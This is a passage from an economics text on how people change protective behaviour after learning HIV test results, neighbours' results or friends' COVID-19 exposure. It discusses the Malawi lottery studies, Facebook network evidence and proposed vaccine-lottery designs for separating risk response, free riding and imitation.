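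Older evidence from San Francisco contradicts both studies. According to Thornton, Boozer and Philipson found that people surprised by a positive result reported 50% less sexual contact, while those surprised by a negative one reported 20% more. Those participants had chosen to be tested, and the results depend on what they told interviewers, which can mislead even in a randomised trial. Baird and colleagues note that in the original analysis of the trial in Kenya and Tanzania, people offered tests reported less unprotected sex with casual partners but had no fewer sexually transmitted infections.

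Thornton's result may be consistent with Gong's. A married farmer who learns he has HIV may buy condoms to protect his wife, while a single man in a city may stop being careful with casual partners. In the earlier model of deciding whether to go out, the two men would differ in h, the utility a person loses by endangering others. The samples also differ, since Thornton's came from randomly selected village households and Gong's from volunteers at city clinics.

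### When the neighbours are tested

Learning a partner's HIV test result can affect how people judge their own risk. Delavande and Kohler (2012), in *The Impact of HIV Testing on Subjective Expectations and Risky Behavior*, found that two years after receiving a negative result, people in Malawi rated their chance of being HIV-positive higher than they would have had they not learned it. This odd effect disappeared among uninfected couples who also learned each other's results.

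Godlonton and Thornton (2013), in *Learning from Others' HIV Testing*, used Thornton's lottery to study whether tests in the rest of the village matter too. By chance, some villages had received more generous vouchers or closer centres than others, so more of their residents learned their results. Two years later, Godlonton and Thornton compared 1,995 HIV-negative people in 117 villages.

For every additional 10% of a village that learned their results, or about four people in the sample, respondents thought 1.3 fewer people they knew had died of AIDS, out of an average of about nine. Their condom use with a current partner fell by 3.8 percentage points, from an average of about 23%. The paper's text gives the fall as 38 points, but its table implies a fall that large only if a village went from nobody learning their results to everybody. The number of people with several partners did not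 change.

The proposed explanation is that villagers had overestimated how common HIV was. Most test results were negative, so as more neighbours learned theirs, people came to see potential partners as safer and took fewer precautions. The models predict this response when p falls, which means even accurate good news can increase the risk of transmission.

The lottery changed how many neighbours were tested without changing who lived in the village, which rules out the common objection that careful people live near other careful people. But it worked less well for villages than for individuals. Vouchers were random for each person, and with only 117 villages, condom use before the tests already differed between villages with different average vouchers. Godlonton and Thornton adjust for earlier condom use, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

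The change could have other explanations. In a village where 10% more people learned their results, a respondent was also more likely to have learned her own, but this probably explains little of the change. In Thornton's study, learning a negative result lowered the chance of buying condoms by an estimated 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If condom use responded equally strongly, a 10-point increase in the chance of learning one's own result would account for only 0.7 of the 3.8 points. Imitation is harder to rule out, since a respondent might have copied neighbours who stopped using condoms after learning they were negative, without revising her own view of the risk. Her partner's test could also have changed the behaviour she reported, because couples decide together.

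The study also does not show a response to particular contacts. It measures the share of the whole village that learned their results, so a respondent may have revised her estimate of local prevalence without hearing about anyone she might sleep with. Researchers could test the network prediction more directly by comparing two people in the same village when, by chance, more of one person's potential partners learned their results.

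### Friends in places with outbreaks

*Social Networks Shape Beliefs and Behavior* (Bailey, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the effect of contacts from that of local prevalence. It uses anonymised Facebook data from the COVID-19 pandemic to compare neighbours with similar characteristics but friends in different places. These neighbours face the same local case count and rules, so if those with friends in badly hit regions stay at home more, local prevalence cannot explain the difference.

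People with friends in badly affected places moved around less. In a working-paper version, Bailey and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in friends' exposure to cases in March 2020 raised the chance of staying at home on a given day by 1.2 percentage points. People with more exposed friends were also more likely to post in support of distancing, and less likely to join groups that wanted to reopen the economy.

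The same pattern could arise because similar people befriend one another. Someone in Ohio with many friends in New York may have an office job that she can do from home, while her neighbour works in a warehouse. Comparing people of similar age and background removes only part of this difference. Bailey and colleagues therefore also use the pandemic's spread from region to region, which changed whose friends were most exposed. Distancing continued to follow friends' exposure, which a fixed trait such as an office job can't explain.

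The changing exposure does not rule out imitation, because friends in a badly hit region also start staying at home when their outbreak begins. A man might cancel a party in response to risk, because his sister in New York described a full hospital, or perhaps out of conformity, because she had cancelled hers. Researchers could separate the two by comparing people whose friends live where there are many cases but movement is normal with people whose friends live where there are few cases but strict rules keep people at home.

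The posts and group memberships suggest that people's opinions changed along with their movements. Bailey and colleagues take this as evidence that friends affected beliefs about the disease, but people can also adopt their friends' opinions without learning anything about the risk.

A Facebook friend is not necessarily a contact as the games define one, either. A friend 500 miles away cannot infect someone she never meets, but her news may still be useful because outbreaks tend to follow social ties. Kuchler, Russel and Stroebel, in *The Geographic Spread of COVID-19 Correlates with the Structure of Social Networks*, found that areas with more ties to two early centres of infection, Westchester County in New York and Lodi in Italy, generally had more confirmed cases by the end of March 2020, even after accounting for distance, income and population density. Someone with friends in Westchester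 may therefore have been right to expect the infection early, so part of the response could reflect a real difference in risk between neighbours.

### Counting contacts

Whether people with more contacts protect themselves more is harder to test, because researchers can randomly assign tests and vouchers but not friendships. Thornton's data allow only a crude comparison. Of the people who had reported having sex in the year before the test, 26% bought condoms at the follow-up, compared with 21% of those who had reported none. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and since people who had reported no sex also bought condoms, current risk was not the only reason for buying them. Only 3.3% of the people who had sex after the results came out reported more than one partner, which is too few to usefully compare people with two partners and people with five.

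Condoms are also a poor test of the prediction because it applies to protection with a flat price, and a couple needs a new condom each time they have sex. A vaccine is a better test.

Even with vaccines, a simple correlation between contacts and vaccination would be weak evidence of how people respond to risk. Suppose a town has 200 hospital workers with 20 contacts each and 800 other residents with 8 each. The hospital vaccinates its staff for free at work, and 60% accept, while 30% of the other residents get vaccinated. People with 20 contacts are then twice as likely to be vaccinated as people with 8 because of where they work, even if nobody has thought about their number of contacts.

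Protection can lead people to keep more contacts, as in the model of Goyal and Vigier. Researchers who surveyed people after a vaccination campaign would find that vaccinated people have more contacts, but could not tell whether this was a result of vaccination or a reason for it. They would also need to record contacts before the vaccine became available.

Friends' choices are no easier to interpret. Suppose half the families in a school trust vaccines and vaccinate 80% of their children, while the other half distrust them and vaccinate 40%. If nine in ten friendships are between children from the same kind of family, 65% of a vaccinated child's friends are vaccinated, compared with 52% of an unvaccinated child's. This gap arises even though no family has copied another or considered anyone else's vaccination. The same gap could also appear in a school where all families started with the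 same opinions, if parents copied the parents of their children's friends.

Free riding should make friends less alike in vaccination status, but a cluster of vaccinated friends doesn't show that parents ignore the protection other children provide. In the example, even if some trusting families declined the vaccine because their child's friends had received it, vaccinated children could still have more vaccinated friends than unvaccinated children do.

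To test whether people respond to their own risk, a health authority could record their contacts, then offer everyone the same vaccine with discounts drawn by lottery. If people do respond, those with 20 contacts should keep buying at prices that deter those with 2. Offering the vaccine at everyone's home would remove differences in access, such as having a clinic at work. To study free riding, the authority could compare people who have the same number of friends but whose friends, by chance, received different numbers of large discounts. Having more friends with large discounts would make a person more likely to vaccinate through copying and less likely through free riding, so the comparison would show which effect was stronger. Measuring each effect separately would also require asking people how their beliefs about the risk had changed.

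### A response is not an equilibrium

These designs estimate how behaviour changes when people receive a particular piece of information, but none directly shows an equilibrium. To establish that the behaviour was a Nash equilibrium, researchers would also need to know how each person valued protection and infection.

The evidence from Malawi suggests that people were not in equilibrium at the start. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, people's beliefs about how common infection is must be correct. Godlonton and Thornton cite research finding that people overestimated HIV prevalence, the chance of transmission and their own likelihood of being infected. Villagers may have made sensible choices given those beliefs, and their condom use changed as test results corrected the beliefs.

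Responses measured in a small trial may also change when a whole country is tested. Gong put the measured responses into a simple epidemic model, using data on beliefs and infections from three countries. In the model, testing lowered new HIV infections in Kenya and Zambia and raised them in Mozambique. When infected people also received antiretroviral drugs early, which make them much less infectious, infections fell sharply in all three countries. The predictions are sensitive to the assumptions. An earlier version, Gong (2011), *HIV Testing and Risky Sexual Behavior*, found that testing raised infections by 30%.

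Those simulations are based on how people react to their own test results. If everyone in a country were tested, people would also hear about their neighbours' results, and in Malawi such news was followed by less condom use. Prevalence would then change too, which would change the value of protection. Baird and colleagues randomised whole areas, which could capture these effects, but they offered tests to only about 22 young women in each area, and the areas averaged 250 households. Most of the women's potential partners learned nothing new about their own status.
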